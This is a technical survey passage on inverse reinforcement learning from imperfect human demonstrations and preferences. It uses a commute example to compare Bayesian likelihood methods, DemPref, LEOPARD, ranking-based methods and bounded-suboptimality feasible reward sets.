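Suppose only two rewards are possible in the commute. Under the first, work is worth 1 and the jam −1, so the back street is the right road. Under the second, the values are swapped, so the main road is right. Each reward has a prior probability of 0.5. The commuter picks the right road on 60 per cent of mornings, and the log contains one trip by the back street and two by the main road.

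A morning on the back street is $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$ times as likely under the first reward as under the second, so it multiplies the odds of the first reward by 1.5, while a morning on the main road divides them by 1.5. If an adviser who is right 90 per cent of the time then says that the back street is better, her remark multiplies the odds by $0.9/0.1 = 9$.

| Evidence | Odds of the first reward | Probability of the first reward |
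|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.50 |
| Three mornings | 2/3 | 0.40 |
| Three mornings and advice that is 90% reliable | 6 | 0.86 |
| Three mornings and advice that is 60% reliable | 1 | 0.50 |

Advice that is 60 per cent reliable counts exactly as much as one more morning in the log, and advice that is 90 per cent reliable counts as much as 5.4 mornings. In the second case, the main road has to lead by six mornings before the log outweighs the advice. In the 2013 linear program, no number of mornings could overturn the advice unless the user had set a negative $\delta$ or dropped the requirement that $\zeta \ge 0$.

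### Boltzmann-rational choice

A fixed reliability treats all mistakes alike, although people usually avoid expensive mistakes more carefully than cheap ones. The most common model of human error therefore makes an action more likely the better it is:

$$P(a \mid s, r) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_r(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q_r(s,b)}} .$$

Researchers call this Boltzmann-rational choice. ADVISE used the formula, without $\beta$, to measure how undecided a learned policy was, but here it describes how a person chooses. The rationality coefficient is $\beta$. At $\beta = 0$ the person chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows she picks the best action more reliably.

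In the commute, the Q-values of the two roads differ by 0.72 under either reward. A commuter who is right 60 per cent of the time has a $\beta$ of about 0.56, and an adviser who is right 90 per cent of the time has a $\beta$ of about 3.05. If the jam were worth −10 instead of −1, the same commuter would take the back street on 90 per cent of mornings.

The same model can score an action preference by the difference in Q-values:

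$$P(a \succ a' \mid s, r) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,[Q_r(s,a) - Q_r(s,a')]}} .$$

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives likelihoods for both stated preferences and observed choices, though it scores the preferences by reward. It points out that calculating the likelihood of a choice requires knowing every option the person had. If the commuter has never heard of the back street, her driving on the main road reveals nothing about which she prefers. Stated preferences avoid this problem because they name both options.

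The logarithm of this likelihood has the same role as the advice margin in the linear program. There, every unit of margin adds the same amount to the objective, which is why the program pushes rewards to their bounds. With $\beta = 3.05$, however, a lead of 0.72 for the advised road has a log-likelihood of −0.11, and doubling the lead raises it only to −0.01. A deficit of 0.72 has a log-likelihood of −2.30. Rewards that already favor the advised road therefore improve the log-likelihood little by widening its lead, while rewards that favor the other road lower it a lot.

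When an expert gives a set of preferred actions and a set of actions to avoid, scoring every pair of a preferred and an avoided action separately would treat one opinion as many independent ones. The program can count the opinion once by scoring only the difference between the worst preferred action and the best avoided one.

The rewards also need a fixed scale, such as a limit on their size, for $\beta$ to be meaningful, because doubling all the rewards and halving $\beta$ leaves every probability the same.

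### A learner that outperforms its demonstrator

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, developed a Bayesian method that uses demonstrations but no stated preferences. The preferences in the title are the demonstrator's own goals, and her recorded behaviour is the only evidence about them.

The model has three layers: a prior over rewards, a prior over the policies a person with a given reward might follow, and the likelihood of the recorded actions under a given policy. The second layer applies the Boltzmann formula to the Q-values of the best policy. The model also estimates the rationality coefficient from the recording, so the user does not need to know in advance how error-prone the demonstrator is.

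The posterior has no simple formula, so they draw samples from it with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm:

1. Draw a candidate reward and a candidate $\beta$ from their priors.
2. Find the best policy for this reward, and use its Q-values in the Boltzmann formula.
3. Calculate how likely the recorded actions are under the resulting policy.
4. If the candidate explains the record better than the current one, replace the current one with it. Otherwise, replace it with a probability equal to the ratio of the two likelihoods.
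5. Save the current reward and return to step 1.

After many rounds, each reward appears among the saved ones roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. (The printed pseudocode also divides the likelihood by the density of the prior, which would cancel the prior's effect, so this is probably a mistake.) Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis found 10,000 samples sufficient. Adding an adviser would change only step 3, where the program would multiply the likelihood of the actions by the likelihood of her remarks.

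The experiments tested the method on randomly generated decision processes and on random mazes in which a move succeeded 70 per cent of the time. A simulated demonstrator chose actions by the Boltzmann formula. The results are averages over 100 runs of each policy's loss, which is how far its value falls short of the best policy's, summed over all states.

The learned policy consistently outperformed the demonstrator, even when the demonstrator was nearly optimal. A second version of the sampler, which also estimates the rewards the demonstrator received, outperformed the demonstrator less reliably. Ng and Russell's linear program, an earlier Bayesian method and a method based on game theory did not improve on the demonstrator on average, and the first two were often considerably worse.

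The commute shows how a learner can outperform its teacher. A commuter who takes the back street on 60 per cent of mornings loses an average of $0.4 \times 0.72 = 0.29$ compared with always taking it. Over enough mornings, the learner becomes nearly certain that she prefers work to the jam. It then plans with this reward instead of copying her mistakes, so it takes the back street every time.

The tests suited the method because the demonstrator made exactly the kind of mistakes the sampler assumed. Her errors were independent, and serious ones were rare. The tests therefore don't show how well the method would work with a person who holds a false belief.

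### When the model of error is wrong

Suppose the learner assumes an adviser is right 90 per cent of the time when she is right only 60 per cent of the time. In the commute example, her remark raises the probability of the first reward to 0.86, when it should be 0.50. More advice doesn't quickly fix this. If she gives three independent remarks and there is no other evidence, at least two of them are wrong 35 per cent of the time, and the learner then assigns at least 90 per cent probability to the wrong reward. Underestimating her reliability is safer, because the learner only takes longer to become confident.

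*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) also concludes, from theory and experiments, that overestimating $\beta$ is particularly harmful and that estimating it from the data helps to avoid this. Using a single $\beta$ for all sources is also risky, because people may find it much easier to answer comparisons than to give demonstrations. Kim and colleagues note that some methods estimate a separate $\beta$ for each demonstrator. Merker and colleagues use a separate $\beta$ for every feature in every question, so that a value of zero removes a feature the person was not asked to consider.

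Errors with a common cause are harder to detect. Suppose the commuter takes the main road on ten mornings in a row. If her errors are independent, the first reward then has a probability of 0.02, and advice that is 90 per cent reliable raises it only to 0.14. Now suppose instead that there is a 40 per cent chance that she is wrong about which road is quicker, and that she acts on the same belief every day. The ten mornings then count as only one piece of evidence, and the first reward has a probability of 0.40 before the advice and 0.86 after it.

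The log is the same in both cases, so choosing the right calculation requires knowledge about the commuter. If she also gives the advice, the same false belief will affect her remarks, and the learner will count its effect a second time as new evidence.

*Human irrationality* (2021) measured how much a wrong model of human error harms reward inference. One simulated person considered only the next few steps. In a grid with one reward near the bottom and another near the top, this person walks to the bottom because the top is too far away to notice. A learner that assumes Boltzmann-rational choice concludes that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one. Across random decision processes and a driving task, using the wrong model harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself did. With the right model, irrational behaviour sometimes made the reward easier to infer.

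Theoretical results are more encouraging about small inaccuracies. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that, under certain assumptions about how people really behave, the error in the learned reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that the Boltzmann model tolerates many departures from its assumptions, while the older assumption of a perfect demonstrator tolerates none. But none of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. The commuter who misjudges the roads is close to the case of wrong transition probabilities, since she and the learner plan with different probabilities.

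*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) proposes applying the Boltzmann idea to whole policies, which allows for a person who makes the same mistake repeatedly. This approach predicted human behaviour better than the usual model, but the paper leaves using it to learn rewards for future work.

### Comparing whole trajectories

Most later research that combines demonstrations with preferences asks people to compare trajectories, or fragments of them, instead of states or actions. If $R(\tau)$ is the total reward along trajectory $\tau$, the usual model is

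$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2 \mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\tau_1)}}{e^{\beta R(\tau_1)} + e^{\beta R(\tau_2)}} .$$

Scoring an action preference requires transition probabilities and a policy, because the preference depends on everything that might follow the action. A trajectory has already happened, so the program only has to add up its rewards. If the commuter goes from home through the jam to work one morning and straight to work on another, the totals after two steps differ by 2 under the first reward. The Q-values of the two roads differ by only 0.72, because the choice of road only changes the chance of a jam. At the commuter's $\beta$ of 0.56, a person would therefore judge the two mornings correctly 76 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the roads.

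A person comparing two trajectories judges how they turned out, which isn't the same as advising what to do. If traffic happens to be light on the main road and heavy on the back street, the person is right to prefer the morning on the main road. The learner still has to work out from the transition probabilities that the back street is the better choice. It also can't tell from one comparison which part of a trajectory the person disliked, whereas an action preference identifies a particular decision. And a comparison covers only the two trajectories shown, while one statement about sets of states can cover hundreds of states, including some the agent has never visited.

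A comparison also contains little information. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, explains that a demonstration reveals a choice at every step, while a comparison reveals only one choice between two trajectories. One answer therefore provides at most 1 bit, whereas ten demonstrated steps with four possible actions each can provide up to 20 bits.

### Demonstrations first, comparisons second

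In Atari games, Ibarz and colleagues (2018) trained on demonstrations first and then refined the result with comparisons. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) uses the same order for robots in an explicitly Bayesian method called DemPref. Demonstrations turn a uniform prior into a rough belief about the reward, and answers to comparisons then narrow it down, with a separate $\beta$ for each source.

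In simulation, a learner with one demonstration and 10 comparisons reached an accuracy that took a learner without demonstrations 30 comparisons in a driving task, 35 in a lunar landing task and 20 in a reaching task with a robot arm. In the reaching task, however, three demonstrations led to slower learning than one. Palan and colleagues explain that these demonstrations were of lower quality and concentrated the learner's belief about the reward in the wrong place. This is what one would expect from a learner that assumes its demonstrator is more reliable than they are.

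Fifteen people then trained a real robot arm in two ways, with five demonstrations or with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. Palan and colleagues had chosen these amounts because they worked about equally well with a simulated teacher. The human teachers, however, thought the combination produced the better robot and preferred to use it again (p = 0.02 for both). Many had struggled to steer the arm by keyboard, so their demonstrations were probably worse than the simulated ones. Participants did not find the combination easier to use, and several complained about waiting about 45 seconds for each new question.

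DemPref takes a shortcut that can reverse the meaning of a demonstration. It describes a trajectory by a list of features $\Phi(\tau)$ and treats the reward as a weighted sum of them, $w \cdot \Phi(\tau)$. Under the Boltzmann model, the probability of a demonstration is

$$P(\tau \mid w) = \frac{e^{\beta\, w \cdot \Phi(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'} e^{\beta\, w \cdot \Phi(\tau')}} ,$$

where the sum covers every trajectory the person could have chosen. This sum depends on $w$, but the published update leaves it out.

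Suppose a robot can carry a cup past a laptop at a distance of 1, 2 or 3 units, and the demonstrator chooses 1. The reward is the distance multiplied by a weight of either +1 or −1, with equal prior odds, and $\beta$ is 1. If the likelihood includes the normalizing sum over the three trajectories, the probability that the weight is positive is 12 per cent, as expected when she chose the smallest distance. Without the sum, the probability is 88 per cent, because a positive weight gives her trajectory a higher reward than a negative one does. Measuring distance from its average of 2 units corrects the error in this example. How much omitting the sum affected the published experiments depends on how Palan and colleagues scaled their features.

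Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis criticised a similar formula in the earlier Bayesian method as ad hoc and probably that method's weakest point. Their own version divides by a sum over the actions available in each state, which is easy to compute with four actions. A sum over whole trajectories usually has far too many terms to compute.

In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) extended DemPref and proved that a learner gains the most information by collecting demonstrations before it chooses its questions. The order matters because a learner with a rough idea of the reward can ask better questions. It doesn't affect how a fixed set of evidence combines, since multiplication gives the same result either way. Their method also avoids questions that a person can't answer, such as whether a car should merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour.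 Under the Boltzmann model, the answer would be nearly random whatever the reward is, so it would provide almost no information.

In 2020, Jeon and colleagues generalised the idea to many kinds of feedback. In their framework, every piece of feedback is a Boltzmann-rational choice from a set of options. A comparison is a choice between two trajectories, and switching a robot off is a choice between letting it continue and stopping it. A demonstration is a choice among all possible trajectories, so computing its likelihood again involves the unmanageable sum. *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (2024) also derives the likelihoods of demonstrations and preferences from one model of choice, and fits a single reward to both at the same time instead of in two stages.

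### LEOPARD

Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, avoid the sum over all possible trajectories by using only those the program has seen. Their algorithm, LEOPARD, translates all feedback into partial orderings, which are lists of statements that one trajectory is better than another and need not cover every pair. It accepts three kinds of feedback:

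- A comparison places one fragment above another.
- A positive demonstration ranks above everything the agent has done so far and will do later in training.
- A negative demonstration, which shows what not to do, ranks below everything the agent does.

If the teacher has also ranked the demonstrations, these rankings become part of the ordering.

To score an ordering $j$, LEOPARD takes each trajectory $\tau_i$ in turn and calculates the probability that a Boltzmann-rational person would choose it over everything ranked below it:

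$$P(<_j \mid \tau_i) = \frac{e^{\beta_j R(\tau_i)}}{e^{\beta_j R(\tau_i)} + \sum_{\tau_k <_j \tau_i} e^{\beta_j R(\tau_k)}} .$$

For a single comparison, this reduces to the two-trajectory formula above. The likelihood of all the feedback is the product of these probabilities. In an example with $\beta = 1$, a positive demonstration has a reward of 2, two agent trajectories each have a reward of 0, and a negative demonstration has a reward of −1. The positive demonstration beats the other three with a probability of 0.76, and each agent trajectory beats the negative demonstration with a probability of 0.73. The likelihood of the feedback is therefore $0.76 \times 0.73 \times 0.73 \approx 0.40$.

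The reward is a neural network, and training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(\text{all feedback} \mid R) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} .$$

The second term penalises sudden changes in reward from one step to the next, which makes the reward easier for an agent to learn from. LEOPARD runs eight rounds of fitting the reward, training the agent on it and collecting new comparisons of the agent's behaviour. It weighs the evidence by likelihood but returns a single reward rather than a posterior, so it doesn't report how uncertain the result is.

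Brown, Ek and Mullins prove that if the loss is at most $\epsilon$, every trajectory $\tau_b$ that the feedback ranks above another trajectory $\tau_a$ satisfies

$$R(\tau_b) - R(\tau_a) > -\frac{1}{\beta}\log(e^{\epsilon} - 1) .$$

When the loss is below $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, the right side is positive, so the reward agrees with every piece of feedback. This guarantee applies only to consistent feedback. If two people with the same $\beta$ give opposite answers about the same pair, those answers alone produce a loss of at least $2 \log 2 \approx 1.39$. A loss above $\log 2$ does not mean that the order is wrong. In the example above, the loss is 0.90 before smoothing even though every trajectory is in the right order.

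If the demonstrator is poor, ranking her demonstrations above all of the agent's behaviour becomes wrong once the agent outperforms her, and training then lowers the reward for the agent's improvements. Comparisons can counteract this, but Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis's method avoids the problem because it never assumes that a demonstration is better than the learner's future behaviour.

#### Results against other methods

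The four test tasks were Half Cheetah, Ant, Lunar Lander and Cliff Walking. In Half Cheetah and Ant, simulated robots with two and four legs learn to run. Cliff Walking is a grid with a cliff along the way to the goal. One baseline, DeepIRL followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), learns a neural-network reward from demonstrations and then refines it with comparisons. The other, AILP, combines comparisons with adversarial imitation learning, which trains a network to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the demonstrator's.

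The table shows the true reward at the end of training, averaged over 16 runs, with each baseline in its best setting for the task. The last row comes from a separate experiment in which the learner received twice as many demonstrations and no comparisons.

| Method | Feedback | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEOPARD | Both | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
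| AILP | Both | 25 | −172 | −684 | 150 |
| DeepIRL, then RLHF | Both | 1,540 | 1 | −1,720 | −766 |
| DeepIRL | Demonstrations only | 1,790 | 849 | −159 | 1,780 |

LEOPARD scored far higher than both baselines in every task when all three used demonstrations and comparisons. But the two-stage baseline did worse in every task than DeepIRL trained on demonstrations alone, so replacing half the demonstrations with comparisons hurt its performance. DeepIRL alone is a stronger competitor, scoring higher than LEOPARD on Cliff Walking and about the same on Lunar Lander.

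#### One kind of feedback or several

Brown, Ek and Mullins also varied the kinds of feedback that LEOPARD received. They kept the total amount roughly constant, so a mixture of two kinds contained half as much of each. Numbers after ± are standard errors.

| Feedback | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 4,960 ± 574 | −252 ± 2 | −163 ± 20 | 1,510 ± 491 |
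| Positive demonstrations | 5,020 ± 555 | 580 ± 199 | −34 ± 26 | 3,000 ± 390 |
| Comparisons and positive demonstrations | 5,650 ± 386 | 670 ± 116 | −140 ± 50 | 2,630 ± 322 |
| Positive and negative demonstrations | 2,870 ± 609 | 883 ± 79 | −169 ± 107 | 754 ± 339 |
| All three | 3,640 ± 603 | 514 ± 133 | −120 ± 11 | 1,580 ± 296 |

The paper describes the full mixture as the best for Cliff Walking, but in its results, positive and negative demonstrations together have the highest average reward, at 883 compared with 514 for the full mixture. These averages exclude runs with extremely low rewards, including three of the 16 runs with positive demonstrations and two of the 16 with the full mixture.

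Brown, Ek and Mullins conclude that combining kinds of feedback often helps, and that comparisons combined with positive demonstrations do consistently well. This mixture clearly beat comparisons alone on Cliff Walking. Its advantage over positive demonstrations alone is much less certain, since it was ahead in two tasks by less than one standard error of the difference and behind in the other two. A user who can get good demonstrations would therefore gain little from replacing half of them with comparisons, at least in these tasks. Negative demonstrations lowered the average in most cases.

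#### Feedback without people

All of this feedback was synthetic. The demonstrations came from agents trained on the true reward, except for the negative demonstrations, which came from agents trained on its opposite. The true reward also determined how the demonstrations were ranked. For the comparisons, a program simulated human error by choosing between fragments according to the same formula that LEOPARD assumes.

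These simulated people were probably much more accurate than real ones. In Half Cheetah, an agent with a total reward of 5,650 over 1,000 steps earns about 181 in a 32-step fragment. If the program compared total rewards, it would pick the worse of two such fragments whose rewards differ by 5 per cent only about once in 8,000 comparisons. The experiments show that LEOPARD can make good use of accurate feedback from several sources, but not that it can resolve a conflict between a careless demonstrator and a mistaken adviser.

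### What likelihoods add to the linear program, and what they cost

The linear program returns one reward whether the evidence for it is strong or weak. A posterior distinguishes a probability of 0.86 from one of 0.50, and in the second case the learner should query the expert again before acting. The learner can also use the posterior to plan cautiously. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses its posterior to choose policies that avoid the worst outcomes under the plausible rewards, and to choose where the next demonstration should start.

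Likelihoods do not have to be linear in the reward, so the program can score advice with the values of the best policy instead of those of the demonstrator's policy. This solves the mountain pass problem, because the program then scores the advice by what a careful driver would gain from following it.

A demonstrator who acts at random also does less harm if the learner estimates the rationality parameter $\beta$. The estimate will be near zero, where every reward makes the demonstrated choices about equally likely. The demonstrations then leave the prior over rewards almost unchanged, and the learner infers the reward mainly from the expert's preferences.

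Estimating a posterior over rewards takes more computation. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that no formula gives the posterior exactly, except in a few special cases. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis's sampler must find the best policy for each of its 10,000 candidate rewards, whereas the 2013 method solves one linear program and then plans once. LEOPARD fits a single reward, which takes less computation but doesn't measure uncertainty.

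The user also has to supply a model of human error. The linear program needs similar judgements for its weights and for $\delta$, but nobody can observe whether an adviser's weight should be 10 or 100. The user can check a claim that an adviser is 90 per cent reliable by asking twenty test questions with known answers. This would measure reliability with a standard error of about 7 percentage points, provided that the adviser is as reliable on the test as on the real questions.

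## What can be learned from imperfect demonstrations without advice

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a learner cannot work out both what people want and how they err from recordings of their behaviour alone, however much data it has. If they are right, logging more of the commuter's mornings would not be enough to separate her preferences from her mistakes, and the learner would still need a model of human error from the user or help from an adviser.

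### One behaviour, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward and a planner. The planner is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, so it includes her skills, biases and false beliefs. A reward and a planner explain her behaviour if the planner, given that reward, produces exactly what she does. They even assume that the learner already knows what she would do in every situation.

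Suppose the commuter takes the main road every morning. At least five explanations fit.

| What she wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| To be at work and avoid the jam | Well, except that she believes the main road is quicker |
| To sit in the jam | Perfectly |
| Nothing in particular | She takes the main road whatever she wants |
| To take the main road for its own sake | She picks the action with the highest immediate reward |
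| To avoid taking the main road | She picks the action with the lowest immediate reward |

A helpful machine would show her the back street in the first case and leave her on the main road in the second. More generally, any reward fits any behaviour, because one can always pair it with a planner that ignores the reward and produces the observed actions. Armstrong and Mindermann show that, whatever a machine does on her behalf, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward that fits her behaviour.

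This problem is worse than ordinary reward ambiguity, which can be reduced by observing the person in new environments. Those observations don't help here, because a person who maximises a reward acts the same in every environment as a person who minimises its negative.

When several explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the explanation. Their argument has five steps.

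1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward can generate the behaviour by running one on the other. Describing the behaviour therefore takes hardly more code than describing the simplest explanation of it.
2. Each of the last three explanations in the table takes only a few more lines than the behaviour itself. For the fourth, the extra lines give a reward of 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else.
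3. These three explanations are therefore about as short as any explanation can be.
4. Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner takes very little code. Every explanation therefore has an opposite that is about equally short.
5. The explanation that people would find reasonable is longer, because it must specify every bias and its strength.

The fifth step is only a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by citing an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to include how strong this effect is and why it is stronger for chocolate than for wine. But the argument doesn't depend entirely on this step. Even if the reasonable explanation were as short as the others, simplicity would still be no reason to prefer it to them or to its opposite.

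### Replies to the argument

One objection is that program length depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, since one could design a language in which the reasonable explanation is a single character, but designing it would require already knowing that explanation. Others have suggested counting a program's running time as well as its length, or requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that some degenerate explanations also run quickly, and that one can divide the complexity between planner and reward in any proportion without making the explanation more reasonable.

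A more promising reply is to look at how a person reaches a decision as well as what she decides. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and decides to call. She may want his money and expect to win, or she may want to flatter him and expect to lose. These two rewards are opposites. She is after the money if she estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are good, but she wants Bob to win if she estimates her chances from his confidence and calls when they are bad. For a computer program, one could read this in the code if the variables mean what their names suggest. For a person, someone would first have to work out which brain processes represent the cards.

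People judge each other's wishes and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that do not come from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a few weak ones will be enough. Ng and Russell assumed that the demonstrator is optimal, while Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis assumed that she makes mistakes less often when they lose more reward.

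Preference advice needs such an assumption too. An adviser's remarks are also behaviour, and an adviser who always recommended the opposite of what she wanted would mislead the learner completely. Armstrong and Mindermann also warn that people's judgements of their own rationality change with the order of the questions and the arguments they have just heard. The argument for advice is that "she is usually right about this junction" is easier to defend than "she is usually right about everything she does". Other assumptions may be even easier to defend. Two that have received particular attention are that someone can rank the demonstrations and that someone knows how bad each demonstrator is.

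### Ranking the demonstrations

Suppose three recorded trips spent five, three and one minutes in traffic jams. Standard IRL treats all three as examples of what to do, so it may learn a reward that favors some time in a jam. If someone ranks the one-minute trip first and the five-minute trip last, a learner can infer that less time in a jam is better, and that a trip without a jam would be better than all three.

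T-REX, which Daniel Brown, Wonjoon Goo and colleagues introduced in 2019, works this way. It uses the two-trajectory formula from the previous section to search for a reward that makes the ranking likely.

D-REX, a sequel from the same year, produces the ranking automatically. It trains a policy to copy the demonstrator, adds increasing amounts of random noise to it, and ranks the noisier trajectories lower. This saves human effort but assumes that noise makes behaviour worse. The assumption is false for the commuter who always takes the main road and meets the jam on 50 per cent of mornings. If she chose her road at random half the time, she would take the back street on a quarter of mornings and meet the jam on only 40 per cent. D-REX would rank these better mornings lower, so it could learn a reward that favours jams.

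Later methods use rankings in other ways. In 2023, Sikchi and colleagues combined expert demonstrations with stored preferences in a game between a reward learner and a policy learner. LEOPARD, from the previous section, ranks demonstrations against the agent's own behaviour.

Even a true ranking can lead to a wrong reward. Kim and colleagues (2026) construct an example with three actions, of which the first is best. A good demonstrator always takes the first action, two mediocre ones nearly always take the second, and a bad one always takes the third. The ranking correctly places each of the other three above the bad demonstrator. If the rewards must add up to 1 and the mediocre demonstrators take the first action no more than 5 per cent of the time, T-REX's formula gives the entire reward to the second action. This fits the data best because the preferred demonstrator favours the second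 action in two of the three comparisons.

The problem arises because nobody compared the good demonstrator with the mediocre ones. By the same formula, adding one comparison that ranks her above either of them is enough to give the first action the highest reward. The comparisons given to T-REX should therefore cover differences near the top of the ranking as well as near the bottom.

### Known limits on how bad a demonstrator is

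Someone may be able to say how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible behaviour, instead of ranking them. Methods that use this information usually look for the feasible reward set, which contains every reward consistent with the data and the stated assumptions. They choose a single reward only after making this set as small as possible.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) start with one optimal demonstrator and add others with known limits on their loss. Their example is a racing team that employs professionals, test drivers and juniors. A worse driver adds information even when a perfect one is available, because the known limit on her loss shows how much her mistakes can matter.

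In the commute, an optimal driver who takes the back street shows only that $r_W \ge r_J$. A second driver takes the main road, which lowers her expected reward by $0.36\,(r_W - r_J)$. If she is known to lose at most 0.36, then $r_W - r_J$ is at most 1. Her choice therefore gives an upper limit on the difference, whereas the first driver's choice and preference advice with $\delta \ge 0$ give only lower limits.

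Poiani and colleagues show that the set shrinks most when the weaker demonstrators act very differently from the optimal one but perform almost as well. A second driver who also takes the back street does not shrink it, and neither does a limit on the loss so loose that every reward satisfies it. Each added demonstrator also requires more data, because the learner must estimate how they behave, and this takes more samples if some demonstrators choose certain actions only rarely.

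### A linear constraint for each demonstrator

A method that requires an optimal demonstrator is unsuitable when every demonstration contains mistakes. The 2026 method of Kim and colleagues does not need one. For each demonstrator $k$, someone sets a bound $\epsilon_k$ on how much worse the demonstrator performs than the best possible policy under the true reward. The learner then keeps every reward under which all the bounds hold.

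Let $d_k(s,a)$ be the share of discounted time that demonstrator $k$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. Her return is then the sum of $r(s,a)\,d_k(s,a)$ over all states and actions, which is linear in the reward. The best possible return involves a maximum over all policies, which is not linear, but one can express the limit on it with an extra number $v(s)$ for each state:

$$v(s) \;\ge\; r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') \qquad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a,$$

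$$(1-\gamma)\sum_s \mu_0(s)\, v(s) \;-\; \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\, d_k(s,a) \;\le\; \epsilon_k \qquad \text{for every } k .$$

Here $\mu_0(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$. The first line makes $v(s)$ at least as large as the value of state $s$ under the best policy. The second line requires the resulting upper bound on the best return to exceed the demonstrator's return by at most $\epsilon_k$. The best policy's values satisfy the first line, so some $v$ satisfies both lines exactly when every demonstrator's loss is within her bound.

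The constraint fits into a linear program because it contains only one maximum and puts an upper bound on it. The new program can therefore compare each demonstrator with the best possible behaviour, whereas the 2013 program had to use the demonstrator's own policy.

### The bounds carry the outside knowledge

Two commuters show where the information comes from. One always takes the main road and the other always takes the back street. Take the two candidate rewards from the previous section, and call them "work" and "jam" after the state that each one favours. Under the work reward, the main-road driver loses 0.72 from home and the other loses nothing. Under the jam reward, the losses are swapped. (The losses here are plain discounted rewards, without the factor $1-\gamma$ in the program above.)

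| Declared bound, main-road driver | Declared bound, back-street driver | Rewards that remain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Both |
| 1 | 0.5 | Work |
| 0.5 | 1 | Jam |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Neither |

The recordings are the same in every row, so which reward remains depends only on the bounds. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, each bound is a normative assumption. It excludes explanations in which the demonstrator reliably does the opposite of what she wants, because her loss would be too large.

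A bound is also one-sided, since it limits how bad a demonstrator could be but cannot show that she is bad. Any reward under which her behaviour is perfect satisfies her constraint, whatever the bound. If the log contains only the main-road driver, no bound can exclude the jam reward. Excluding it requires a second driver with a tighter bound, or a remark from an adviser that the back street is better.

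### Why the set shrinks

Each new demonstrator adds a constraint, so the feasible set can shrink but never grow. It shrinks exactly when the new demonstrator's loss under some remaining reward would exceed her declared bound. If all the declared bounds are correct, the true reward stays in the set.

Kim and colleagues also give a simpler condition that guarantees shrinkage. Their theory scales the rewards of all state-action pairs to be non-negative and add up to 1. Suppose that earlier demonstrators have used $n$ such pairs, and that the newcomer spends a share $\alpha$ of her time on others. The set must shrink if

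$$\epsilon_{\text{new}} < \frac{\alpha}{n} .$$

The proof uses a reward that equals $1/n$ on every pair seen so far and zero elsewhere. All the earlier demonstrators are perfect under this reward, so it is in the set. The new demonstrator loses exactly $\alpha/n$ under it, so a bound smaller than $\alpha/n$ removes this reward from the set.

With 50 known pairs and a newcomer who spends a fifth of her time elsewhere, this condition requires a bound below 0.004. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and newcomers with larger bounds can still shrink the set by excluding other rewards.

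### Two ways to recover the right rewards

The aim is to keep only rewards under which the truly optimal policy is optimal or nearly so, but a smaller set may still contain others. Kim and colleagues prove that either of two conditions is enough to exclude those other rewards, provided that the bounds are true.

The first condition is that some weighted mixture of the demonstrators behaves close to optimally. Under every remaining reward, the optimal policy's loss is at most the total difference between the mixture's behaviour and optimal behaviour, plus the mixture's average bound. For example, if the total difference is 0.05 and the average bound is 0.02, the loss is at most 0.07. This result is reassuring but unsurprising, since good demonstrators make IRL easier.

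The second condition is coverage, and it allows every demonstrator to be poor. Call a reward wrong if the optimal policy loses more than $\delta$ under it. For every wrong reward $\tilde r$, there must be a demonstrator whose constraint excludes it. To see how this can happen, compare $\tilde r$ with a correct reward $r'$. The demonstrator's loss under $\tilde r$ is the sum of three numbers:

- The optimal policy's own loss under $\tilde r$, which is more than $\delta$.
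- The change in the optimal policy's lead over the demonstrator when $r'$ is replaced by $\tilde r$. The condition requires this to be positive.
- The demonstrator's loss under $r'$, which must be within $\delta$ of her declared bound.

Together these losses exceed the bound, so the wrong reward $\tilde r$ is ruled out. For example, suppose $\delta$ is 0.02 and a demonstrator with a bound of 0.30 loses 0.28 under $r'$. If the optimal policy loses 0.05 under $\tilde r$, the demonstrator loses more than 0.33, which exceeds her bound. With a bound of 0.40, $\tilde r$ might not have been ruled out.

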